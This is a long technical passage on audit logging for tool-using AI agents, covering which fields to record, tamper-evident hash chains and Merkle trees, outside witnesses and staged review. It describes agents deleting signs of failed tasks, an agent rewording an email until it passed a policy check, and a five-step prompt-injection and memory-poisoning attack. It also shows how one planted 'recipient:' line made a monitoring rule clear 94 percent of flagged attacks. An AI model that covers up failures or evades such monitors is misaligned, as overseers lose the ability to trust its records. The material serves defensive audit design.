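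Omitting a tool call's arguments does the most damage to a log. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. They therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of needed fields recorded for each logged action. The accountant's log from January would score 100 percent on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

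The policy version is easy to forget because the current rules seem obvious. Suppose the company lets its agent pay up to 2,000 euros without approval, then lowers the limit to 1,000 in December. An auditor who checks November's payments against the December rules will wrongly flag unapproved payments between 1,000 and 2,000 euros as violations. The company also has to keep the old versions of the rules, since an auditor can't use a version number without the text it refers to.

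Records of refused calls also help an auditor interpret the calls that went through. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log shows only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent reworded a message until it got past the check.

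Missing steps are also hard to notice. A log without an approval entry could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase of a run, such as an approval or a retry, but they consider this an open problem. For Ana's payments, the mediator can write "no approval required" instead of leaving the field empty.

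The delegation chain is simple when Ana gives the task to the payment agent herself. It gets longer if she tells an office assistant to deal with the month's invoices, and that agent passes invoice 4821 to the payment agent, which uses another company's add-on to read the supplier's file. If the add-on misreads the amount, a log that names only the payment agent won't show that Ana started the task or that an outside add-on took part. Nian and colleagues found this gap in Aegis, their own group's mediator. It records the tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, but only the immediate caller and session, not the whole chain behind them. Capturing the chain is harder because each agent has to pass it on to the next, and agents built with different software don't share a format for it.

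The record has no field for the model's reasoning, which is a less reliable kind of evidence than a record of what happened.

### What recorded runs leave out

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much an auditor could decide from existing logs. They took runs that other researchers had recorded and replayed them through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about order and timing. The rules were in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language in which a rule can apply to every payee or file separately ("first-order") and can include time limits ("metric"). For example, a rule might require that every payment follow an approval for the same payee within the previous 24 hours.

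The main test used five general rules. Each required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or its settings

Kekatos and colleagues applied them to GPT-4o's recorded runs on AgentDojo and to STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one.

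The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1 percent) and 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8 percent). They also flagged 36 of 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack (29.3 percent). With so few attack-free runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 38 percent. Even 22 percent would be too high for a mediator that blocks calls, though it might be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review.

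The false alarms came mainly from information missing from the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule against payments without approval flagged every payment, honest or fraudulent. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In STAC, only 6 of the 483 chains contained explicit approvals. Neither collection had real timestamps, so neither could be used to test rules with time limits. To show what a time limit adds, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs, in which the monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

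The approvals were missing because the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and has no chance to approve anything while the agent works alone. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5 percent of τ-bench's 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before such a change. If a company adds an approval field to its log, the field will stay empty unless the agent's work includes a step where somebody approves something.

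Logging more fields wouldn't catch every kind of harm either. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, the same rules flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved bad advice, misinformation or leaked private information, where the harm was in the wording.

### Recording where a value came from

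The rules became more precise where the recorded runs did contain useful history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the normal run, the money goes to a supplier that appears in the past transactions, while in the attacked run it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The payment calls look alike, and only the source of the account number distinguishes them.

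They therefore replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the payee hasn't appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient of a transaction. On 25 harmless banking runs, this cut the false alarm rate from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

But the new rule was easy to bypass. The monitor treated an account as a known payee if its number followed a label such as "recipient:" anywhere in the run's earlier messages. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line, naming the attacker's account, to each of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. The rule then cleared 94 percent of them. A similar rule for email recipients cleared 99 percent of 203 flagged runs after the same kind of change. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the monitor checked only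 for the labelled format.

The fix was to trust an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. With that change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before. The two versions give identical results on clean logs, so a company that tests its rules only on ordinary runs could easily choose the weak one.

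For this reason, the data-source field in Ana's record contains a call number instead of a phrase such as "from the payee register". Anyone who can email the company can write that phrase, but the mediator assigns the call numbers and can check that call 3 was a lookup_payee call that returned this account. Kekatos and colleagues point out that this repair fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or tamper with the tool that answers it, and that a false entry in the payee register would pass as genuine.

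Kekatos and colleagues end by proposing twelve fields for every recorded event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after and trust domain. The trust domain records whether information came from somewhere the company trusts. The two state fields would be worth adding to Ana's record, for instance as the account balance before and after the payment. They would let an auditor confirm the effect of a call without relying on the tool's own result. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording the extra fields adds little overhead, because the harness has the information at the moment of the call.

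The twelve fields suit a researcher who wants to replay runs against new rules. A company that has to answer for its decisions also needs the log to record the policy version, the mediator's decision and delegation chains longer than one actor.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Many companies already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. It records each operation, from start to finish, as a span. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields that spans about models, agents and tools should use. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* explains which of them a tool call's span should contain. These fields compare with Ana's record as follows.

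| Field in Ana's record | Coverage in OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|
| Run and call | Identifiers for the conversation and the call |
| Time | Start and end of each span |
| Tool | Name, type and description, but no version |
| Arguments | Optional, and off by default |
| Result | Optional, off by default, and only if the call succeeded |
| Policy version and decision | None |
| Approval | None |
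| Delegation chain | The agent's identifier, name and version, but nobody behind it |
| Data sources | An identifier for a database or document store, but no link from an argument to its source and no trust label |

The conventions also have fields that Ana's record lacks, such as the model that produced the call and the number of tokens it used. These help a developer find out why an agent was slow or expensive. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the agent fields also serve developers. They identify the build of the software that ran, which a developer needs to trace a fault, but an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent and under what limits.

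With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace may lack details that an audit log needs. With the optional fields off, a span for Ana's payment might show that send_payment ran at 14:02 and took two seconds, but not who received the money or how much was sent. OpenTelemetry leaves out the content of messages by default because it is often large and sensitive, and privacy rules may restrict where a company can keep it. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This would also work for an audit log, provided the company keeps the content for as long as the records that refer to it.

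Another problem is that tracing systems often keep only a sample of their spans to save space. The conventions specify which fields should be available when the system chooses which spans to keep. A sample is fine for measuring average speed, but it means the company can't infer from a missing record that a payment didn't happen. The company therefore has to exempt any call that has an effect from sampling.

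The conventions are also still changing. They have moved to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*. A company that adopts them should record which version it used, or an auditor may misread the fields.

### What happens between tool calls

An auditor with a perfect record of every tool call may still be unable to explain why the agent made a particular one. Between calls, the harness may shorten the model's input, save notes for later runs or restore an earlier version after a failure. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that the harness should record every such movement of information, which they call a state transfer. They distinguish eight kinds.

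| Transfer | What the harness does | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Adds a tool's result to the model's input | The source of the text, its trust label and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories | A fingerprint of each item, and whether any control enforces the written rules |
| Compaction | Replaces older parts of the input with a summary | The user's instructions and key identifiers before and after, and a link to the full text |
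| Memory write | Saves information for later runs | Who wrote the entry, where it came from and how far to trust it |
| Consolidation | Merges or rewrites saved memories | The original entries, and any that the merger replaced |
| Action | Carries out a tool call | The call, its approval, the number of times the agent has used that approval, and its data sources |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Which version of each store it restored, and which outside effects had already happened |
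| Delegation | Gives part of the task to another agent | The task, data and permissions it passed on, and the result that came back |

A log of tool calls covers only the action row and perhaps part of the observation row. The fingerprints in the table are hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. If the text changes, its hash changes too.

Transfers can go wrong in three ways. The harness can let in content that nobody has checked, such as a web page with hidden instructions. It can lose information when it rewrites text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which compaction preserved only 17 percent of users' constraints on average. They cite another in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Finally, the harness can restore some parts of the system but not others.

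Rollback is the least obvious of these because part of the state is on another computer, the server that runs the model. The server keeps a KV cache of intermediate calculations from text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to repeat them. If the harness deletes a failed attempt from the conversation but the server keeps the cache, the deleted text can still influence the model. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases.

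### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia describe a failure that passes through several transfers. For example, suppose Ana's agent can also read web pages and save memories, and she has told it never to share order forecasts with suppliers.

1. The agent opens a long web page about a supplier. Hidden in the page is an instruction to send the company's order forecasts to a certain address every month.
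2. The page nearly fills the model's input, so the harness compacts it. The summary leaves out Ana's instruction about forecasts.
3. The harness saves part of the page to memory, including the monthly forecast and the address.
4. A month later, in a new session, the harness loads that memory into the model's input, and the agent emails the forecasts to the address.
5. Somebody notices and rolls the agent's workspace back to an earlier state. The server keeps its cache from the bad session, so what the agent read there may still affect what it does next.

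The mediator might well have released the email, because Ana gave her instruction in conversation and nobody turned it into a rule the mediator could check. In a log of tool calls, an investigator would find a web page the agent read in October and an email it sent in November, with nothing to connect them.

With a record of every transfer, the investigator can work backwards from the email. She can use the action record to find the memory that supplied the address, and that memory's record to find the web page, which is labeled untrusted. The compaction record lists Ana's instruction before the summary but not after it. The rollback record shows that the harness restored the workspace without starting a fresh cache, so the company can see that its cleanup isn't finished.

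These records require more trust in the harness than a log of tool calls does. A mediator can run outside the harness and still record every call, but only the harness can record what it cut from a summary or loaded from memory. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker can't alter the harness or its record store, and they exclude a compromised harness or model server from their analysis. A harness is usually a much larger program than a mediator, so it is further from meeting Anderson's condition that people be able to verify the whole mechanism. A sensible company would still have the mediator record calls and treat the harness's records as additional evidence about their causes.

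Some of the information may also be unavailable. A company that rents a model through a commercial service usually can't see the server's cache. In that case, Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness record that the cache was hidden and, after a rollback, resend the whole input in a way that doesn't reuse the cache.

### Testing the transfer records

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness layer that records all eight transfers and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were harmless. The other half contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each:

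- a hidden instruction with a forged source
- a user's constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that lost the limits on its use
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the old cache in place
- a helper agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry's spans for generative AI. The table shows how many of the faulty runs could be detected from each log (the recall), how many harmless runs were wrongly flagged, and how often the fault could be traced to the exact step where it began.

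| What the log contained | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Original step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight transfers, with a model's checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The log of tool calls revealed 20 of the 120 faults, and the full records revealed 118. The spans produced false alarms for much the same reason as the AgentDojo runs did. They contained no lasting record of approvals, so the check flagged privileged actions that someone had approved.

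Fixed code caught most of the faults. It can compare fingerprints, look for a missing invoice number or count how often the agent has used an approval. It missed only the summaries that kept every identifier but dropped a constraint, which changed the meaning. Finding those requires a language model that compares the summary with the user's instructions, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

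Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see which mattered most for finding the original step. Without the links between each piece of information and its source, the success rate fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Without the links to approvals and server caches, it fell to 65.0 percent, and without the before-and-after comparisons of each rewrite, to 83.3 percent. If a company can add only one of these groups to its log of tool calls, these results suggest choosing the links between information and its source.

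The main weakness of the test is that Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records. For example, they planted a reused approval and included a field that counts uses, and they left an old cache in place and included a field that identifies the cache. A high score was therefore to be expected. It shows that the fields are sufficient for these six faults, but not how often such faults occur in real work or how many others the records would miss. The low score for tool calls also partly reflects the design, since most of the faults occurred in places such a log doesn't cover. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests with live models and production systems.

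The overhead is easier to measure, and it is small. Across 20,000 recorded transfers, the average record took up 524 bytes. For seven of the eight types of transfer, the median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 millionths of a second. Compaction took 81.6 millionths because the code has to compare the text before and after. A run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records. A very large operator with a million such runs each day would produce about half a terabyte.

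These figures leave out larger demands on storage and computation. The records contain identifiers and fingerprints, so the full emails, web pages and transcripts must be stored separately. Checking a summary with a language model adds a model call each time. Agents that work by looking at a screen need even more storage, because their screenshots must be saved before the screen changes. Archiving full screenshots for a thousand transfers can take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

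How much of this a company needs depends on how its agent works. Ana's original agent finishes an invoice in six calls, keeps no memory and never fills its input, so most of the eight transfers never occur. Her company can rely on the payment record above, with a source for every argument. An agent that works on a project for weeks, saves notes and hands tasks to other agents goes through all eight transfers, and a list of its tool calls will often show what it did but not why.

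## Protecting the log from alteration and omission

### Who might falsify the log

A record of the payment for invoice 4821 is good evidence only if nobody has changed it. The agent might delete signs of a failed task, as agents did in research that Steinder and Franke cite. An intruder who takes over a computer might erase evidence of the intrusion. The company that operates the agent might want to change the record if Norte Supplies sues it.

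Storage permissions can keep the agent from altering the log. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. Ordinary code, not the model, writes every record. Ana's company could put the log on its own server, where the mediator's account can add records but not edit or delete them, and where the agent has no account. The agent could then affect the log only by making calls. It could still flood the log with pointless calls, a problem Shah and Kathrotia leave open.

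Permissions protect the log less against intruders and the company itself. An intruder with administrator rights on the log server can ignore them, and the company can give itself those rights at any time. Against both, the realistic aim is to detect changes rather than prevent them. Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
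| 0. None | No way to verify the records | Anyone with access can change a record unnoticed |
| 1. Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder records | No cryptography protects the content of each record |
| 2. Hash-chained | Changing one record breaks the links after it | Someone can recompute the whole chain |
| 3. Signed | An outsider can check who signed the records | The holder of the signing key can sign a false history |

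Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Aegis is at level 3. Companies should choose a level before the agent starts work, because a signature added later can't show whether the log was changed before it was signed.

### How a hash chain works

Hashes, the fingerprints mentioned earlier, suit this job because nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record also depends on the hash before it:

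h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here H is the function that computes a hash, r_i is the i-th record, and h_0 is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows three records from Ana's log, with invented four-character hashes (SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters). After the payment, somebody changes the amount in record 2 from 1,840 to 1,480 euros, and an auditor recomputes the hashes.

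| Record | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana approves 1,840 euros for Norte Supplies | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | Yes |
| 2. send_payment, now showing 1,480 euros | 9c07 | e52b | No |
| 3. The bank accepts transfer 90417 | b418 | 71dd | No |

Record 3 fails although nobody touched it, because its hash depends on the hash of record 2. If the forger replaces 9c07 with e52b, record 2 passes but record 3 still fails. To hide the change, he has to recompute every hash from record 2 to the end of the log.

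A computer can rebuild a plain chain in very little time, and doing so requires no secret. Anyone who can write to the log can therefore replace the chain with a false one that passes every check. Removing the latest records is even easier. If a forger deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain. The company could also keep two valid chains with different payments in them, and show one to its auditor and the other to Norte Supplies.

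### Signatures and outside witnesses

If the hashes depend on a secret key, an intruder without the key can't recompute them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain in which each hash also depends on such a key and on the record's sequence number. In 500 trials on ten-record logs, the check caught every attempt to modify, delete, reorder or forge records. But the deletions all removed a record from the middle of the log, so the trials didn't cover removal of the latest records.

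Anyone who checks these hashes needs the same key and could use it to forge records. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The mediator signs with a private key, and Norte Supplies can check the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. But the company still holds the mediator's private key, so it can rewrite its log and sign the result.

The company can no longer change or delete records unnoticed if an outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose the witness's note for Friday is "3 records, b418". If the company later deletes record 3 or changes record 2, it cannot produce a three-record chain that ends in b418. For a small company, it may be enough to email the two values to an outside accountant every evening. The accountant learns nothing about the payments, but records added since the last email remain unprotected.

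The company could still send different hashes to different witnesses. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this by having auditors exchange the signed hashes they receive. Two different signed hashes for the same number of records prove that the company has kept two versions of the log. Under *tlog-cosignature*, a specification for public logs, each witness signs a statement that it has checked the log's consistency. Readers can require several of these signatures before they trust a record.

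These protections depend on someone checking the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log isn't tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular record.

### Proving one record among a million

Checking a hash chain is slow when the log is long. A witness needs every record added since Friday to confirm that today's log still contains Friday's. Norte Supplies would also need other records to verify a single payment, and the company wouldn't want to show it payments to other suppliers.

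A Merkle tree makes both proofs short. The company hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For four records:

root = H(H(H(r_1), H(r_2)), H(H(r_3), H(r_4)))

To prove that the log contains the payment r_2, the company sends Norte Supplies that record and two hashes, H(r_1) and H(H(r_3), H(r_4)). Norte Supplies hashes r_2, hashes the first hash together with the result, then hashes that value together with the second hash, and compares the final value with the root that a witness holds. If they match, r_2 was in the log when the company computed that root.

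Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison, proving that a log of 80 million events contained a randomly chosen event could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

A second kind of proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. A witness can use it to verify that a log has only grown, without downloading the whole log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines these proofs for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Each proof needs at most one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, so a log of a million records needs at most 21 hashes.

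Under Certificate Transparency, anyone who submits a certificate also gets a signed receipt. If the log's keeper later can't prove that the log contains the certificate, the receipt is evidence against the keeper. Ana's company could likewise give her a signed receipt for each approval. If an approval later disappeared from the log, she could prove that the company had accepted it.

Short proofs don't stop a log's keeper from showing different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues admit that a keeper who does this can evade their protocol's checks, so they say users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

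### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods for disputes between organisations that don't trust each other. Their recorder turns every tool call into a record and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 records, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

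M_t is the root for batch t. The recorder posts R_t, which is 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain, which serves as the witness. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold and no single company can rewrite. The recorder can encrypt each record's content with a separate key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The table shows how often each version of the recorder revealed the tampering.

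| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | With the public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the final record, which has no later record to expose them. It caught the other 90 percent of changes, but evidently only because the attacks left the later hashes alone. An intruder who recomputed those hashes could have changed any record without the chain detecting it, and the trees would have failed too if their roots were on the same machine.

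The recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Closing a batch and signing its root took about 30 milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that posting the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Both costs vary with fees.

An intruder can still rewrite whatever the recorder hasn't yet posted. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed. Ana's log grows by 3,000 records a year, so a batch would take about 12 days to fill, and her company should close batches on a timer instead. An operator can also delay posting on purpose, and nobody will notice unless someone watches for late roots.

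Few companies need a blockchain to protect their logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that an agreed timestamping service or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper between two parties with a common auditor. A public blockchain is useful when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral witness. Somebody still has to store the records, because a 32-byte root hash can prove that a log existed but can't restore its contents.

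### Giving the customer a log to verify

A company that buys an agent service usually has to accept the vendor's account of what the agent did. Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, gives the customer a hash-chained log that anyone can verify without a key or the vendor's permission. Zorz reported in *Halo-record* (August 2026) that the package's users were still mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan told Zorz that vendors adopt it "because it closes deals".

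The package logs a hash of each tool call's arguments and a summary that leaves out secrets and personal data, but never the raw arguments. This protects customers' data, but an auditor may be unable to check a payment's exact amount from the log alone. The vendor has to keep the original arguments elsewhere so the auditor can check them against the hash.

Since the vendor controls the chain, it could delete the records of a bad day and recompute the hashes. Halo-record therefore supports an outside witness that receives only the number of records and the latest hash. According to the package's documentation, *halo-record*, a witness that the vendor runs reassures only the vendor. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need one.

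The witness receives only a count and a hash of the records that exist, so it can't help with records that the vendor never wrote, although the documentation also presents it as a remedy for those.

### Events that nobody recorded

A log can pass every check described so far and still leave out an unapproved payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent makes two approved payments and logs both. In the other, it also makes a third payment without approval and does not log it. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any witness's notes are identical in both histories, so an auditor who has only these cannot conclude that every payment was approved.

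Logs can be incomplete in ordinary use too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. When a model replies with several tool calls, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for just one, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked calls that the model had made. SWE-agent never executed those calls, so the gaps hid only attempted actions, but nothing in the records showed that anything was missing.

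Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to another coding tool, aider, and made the tool write false records. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

The remedy is to keep a second record that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger outside the harness, at the points where it exchanged messages with the model and acted on the environment. They compared the two records to find events missing from the harness's record and events that appeared only there, which they treated as invented. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 planted changes and flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

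Ana's company already has a second record of its payments, the bank statement. The mediator can put the run and call number in each transfer's reference field so that the two records are easy to match. If a payment appears only on the statement, either it didn't go through the mediator or its log record has gone missing. If the log shows a payment as completed but the statement doesn't include it, the bank needs to explain why.

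A mismatch between two logs can have more than one explanation. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a signed log contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the signed log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last explanation.

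Some effects, such as the deletion of a local file, leave no record with an outside party like a bank or mail gateway. The company can keep a system-call log outside the agent's container, but it writes that log too, so the log gives a suspicious customer little extra assurance.

Special hardware may eventually help with this. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and proposes pairing it with something closer to a sealed flight recorder. The mediator would run in a protected part of the processor, which would certify which program was running, so an outsider could check that the company used the published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as future work. The hardware would make the recorder harder to disable, but it wouldn't reveal a payment made from an unprotected computer with another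 copy of the bank credentials.

### Recording before and after a call

An honest mediator can also lose a record if it crashes at the wrong moment, so it saves an intent record before it releases a call and an outcome record once the tool replies. Databases have long used a similar method called write-ahead logging. After a restart, the log for Ana's payment can be in one of three states.

| Records in the log | What the company knows |
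|---|---|
| No intent record | The mediator did not release the payment |
| An intent record only | The payment may or may not have happened |
| Both records | The bank's reply, as the mediator received it |

When only the intent record exists, the mediator should add a record marked "outcome unknown". Writing "failed" would be a guess and could lead to a second payment. After checking with the bank, the mediator can add another record with the answer. It should never edit the earlier entry, since a later reader may need to know that the outcome was uncertain for a time. Retrying is safe only if the bank recognises a repeated request and ignores it. Otherwise, a person should decide whether to retry.

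Sequence numbers help reveal missing records. If the mediator numbers every call as it arrives, including those it refuses, a log that goes from 5 to 7 is missing a record. The mediator should include the number in the data it hashes and signs, so that nobody can renumber the records to hide a gap. Two mediators running in parallel need either a shared counter or separate number series. Sequence numbers don't reveal calls that bypassed the mediator, because those calls never received a number.

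### When the logging system fails

The company has to decide beforehand whether the agent stops or continues when the log can't record a call, for example because its disk is full or its server is unreachable. For payments, the mediator should refuse the call, because the guarantee depends on every payment having a record. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the log until it fails and then make unrecorded payments.

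Refusing calls also has a drawback, since the same flood would stop all of the company's payments. Limits on each agent's calls and a reserve of disk space make this less likely. Local reads change nothing outside, so they could continue briefly with their records in a temporary store. The hardest cases are tasks where stopping halfway does damage, such as moving a live database. For these, the company may prefer to let the agent finish a short, approved list of steps and record the gap as soon as logging resumes.

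Losing contact with an outside witness is less urgent. The Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue when the blockchain is unavailable and posts the missing roots later, but more records are exposed to rewriting in the meantime. Ana's company could accept a day without its witness and suspend payments if the outage lasts longer.

An auditor shouldn't treat a lost record as proof of wrongdoing. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that lost a log while moving it to new storage. The log should have shown the approval for an email. They class the email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

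### True records of false results

A signature proves that the mediator recorded a reply, but it doesn't prove that the reply was true. Suppose the bank's software has a fault and replies "accepted, reference 90417" without moving any money. The mediator records the reply exactly, signs it and sends the latest hash to the accountant. Every later check of the log will succeed, even though Norte Supplies hasn't received its 1,840 euros.

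The same applies if an intruder controls the mediator while it is writing log entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise to protect only entries written before the break-in, because an intruder in full control can write false entries that are valid in every technical respect.

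## Reviewing logs and reconstructing incidents

An accurate log helps only if somebody reads it. Ana's payment agent produces about 3,000 records a year, which an accountant could read in a few days. A company with hundreds of agents may produce that many in minutes, so it has to review them in stages. Software checks every record against fixed rules, a language model reads the runs it flags, and people read the few that still look wrong. When they confirm a problem, they trace it to its cause.

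### Review in stages

The review starts with fixed rules because they cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same log. At Ana's company, one rule could compare the payments in the log with the bank statement, and another could look for gaps in the sequence numbers. A failure of either check should go straight to a person. Other rules only flag runs for a closer look, such as one where the agent read an email from an unknown sender and then paid a new account.

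The model reads each selected run with the task. It may detect that the unknown sender misspelled Norte Supplies' name, even though nobody had written a rule about such misspellings. It should list the records behind its verdict so a person can check them without reading the whole run. The person then decides whether the agent broke a rule and whether to suspend it.

According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models to monitor other models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring for the company's own agents: probes that read a model's internal activity, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond after the fourth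 layer.

Reviewers also need to look at whole runs, because a long run can go wrong gradually. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access until it had added monitoring of entire runs.

Stopping an agent can take much longer than detecting a problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company whose agent can send money should decide beforehand who may suspend it, and let that person do so before the review is finished.

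People should also read a random sample of the runs that nothing flagged. Otherwise the company will find false alarms but not the problems its flags missed. The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 100 random runs, as many as 3 percent of the unflagged runs could still contain a problem.

### What a cheap first stage saves and misses

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measures how much a rule-based first stage saves. Some rules check a single feature of an action, such as its type or a pattern in its arguments. Others check for a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule fires, an auditing model receives the task, the recent records and a description of the rule, then rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run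 after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones.

The same model also wrote the rules. It started with a single rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds, it studied harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless ones that it had flagged, and revised both the rules and the auditor's instructions. The system kept a revision only if it raised this score:

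J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the auditor uses per run, and C₀ is the number it used at the start. Under this formula, halving token use from C₀ is worth as much as catching 5 percent more of the harmful runs. A bank would probably want to give token use less weight.

The system can block an action before it happens, but the main test replayed finished runs, as a later review would. Four older models, including GPT-4o, had produced the runs on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 simulated office tasks in which agents do harm because somebody asks them to or because they are careless. Zhang and colleagues kept the 303 runs on which the benchmark's two labelling methods agreed, and set aside 149 of these, including 81 harmful ones, for the final test. Claude Sonnet 5.5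 was both the auditor and the rule writer.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Model reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
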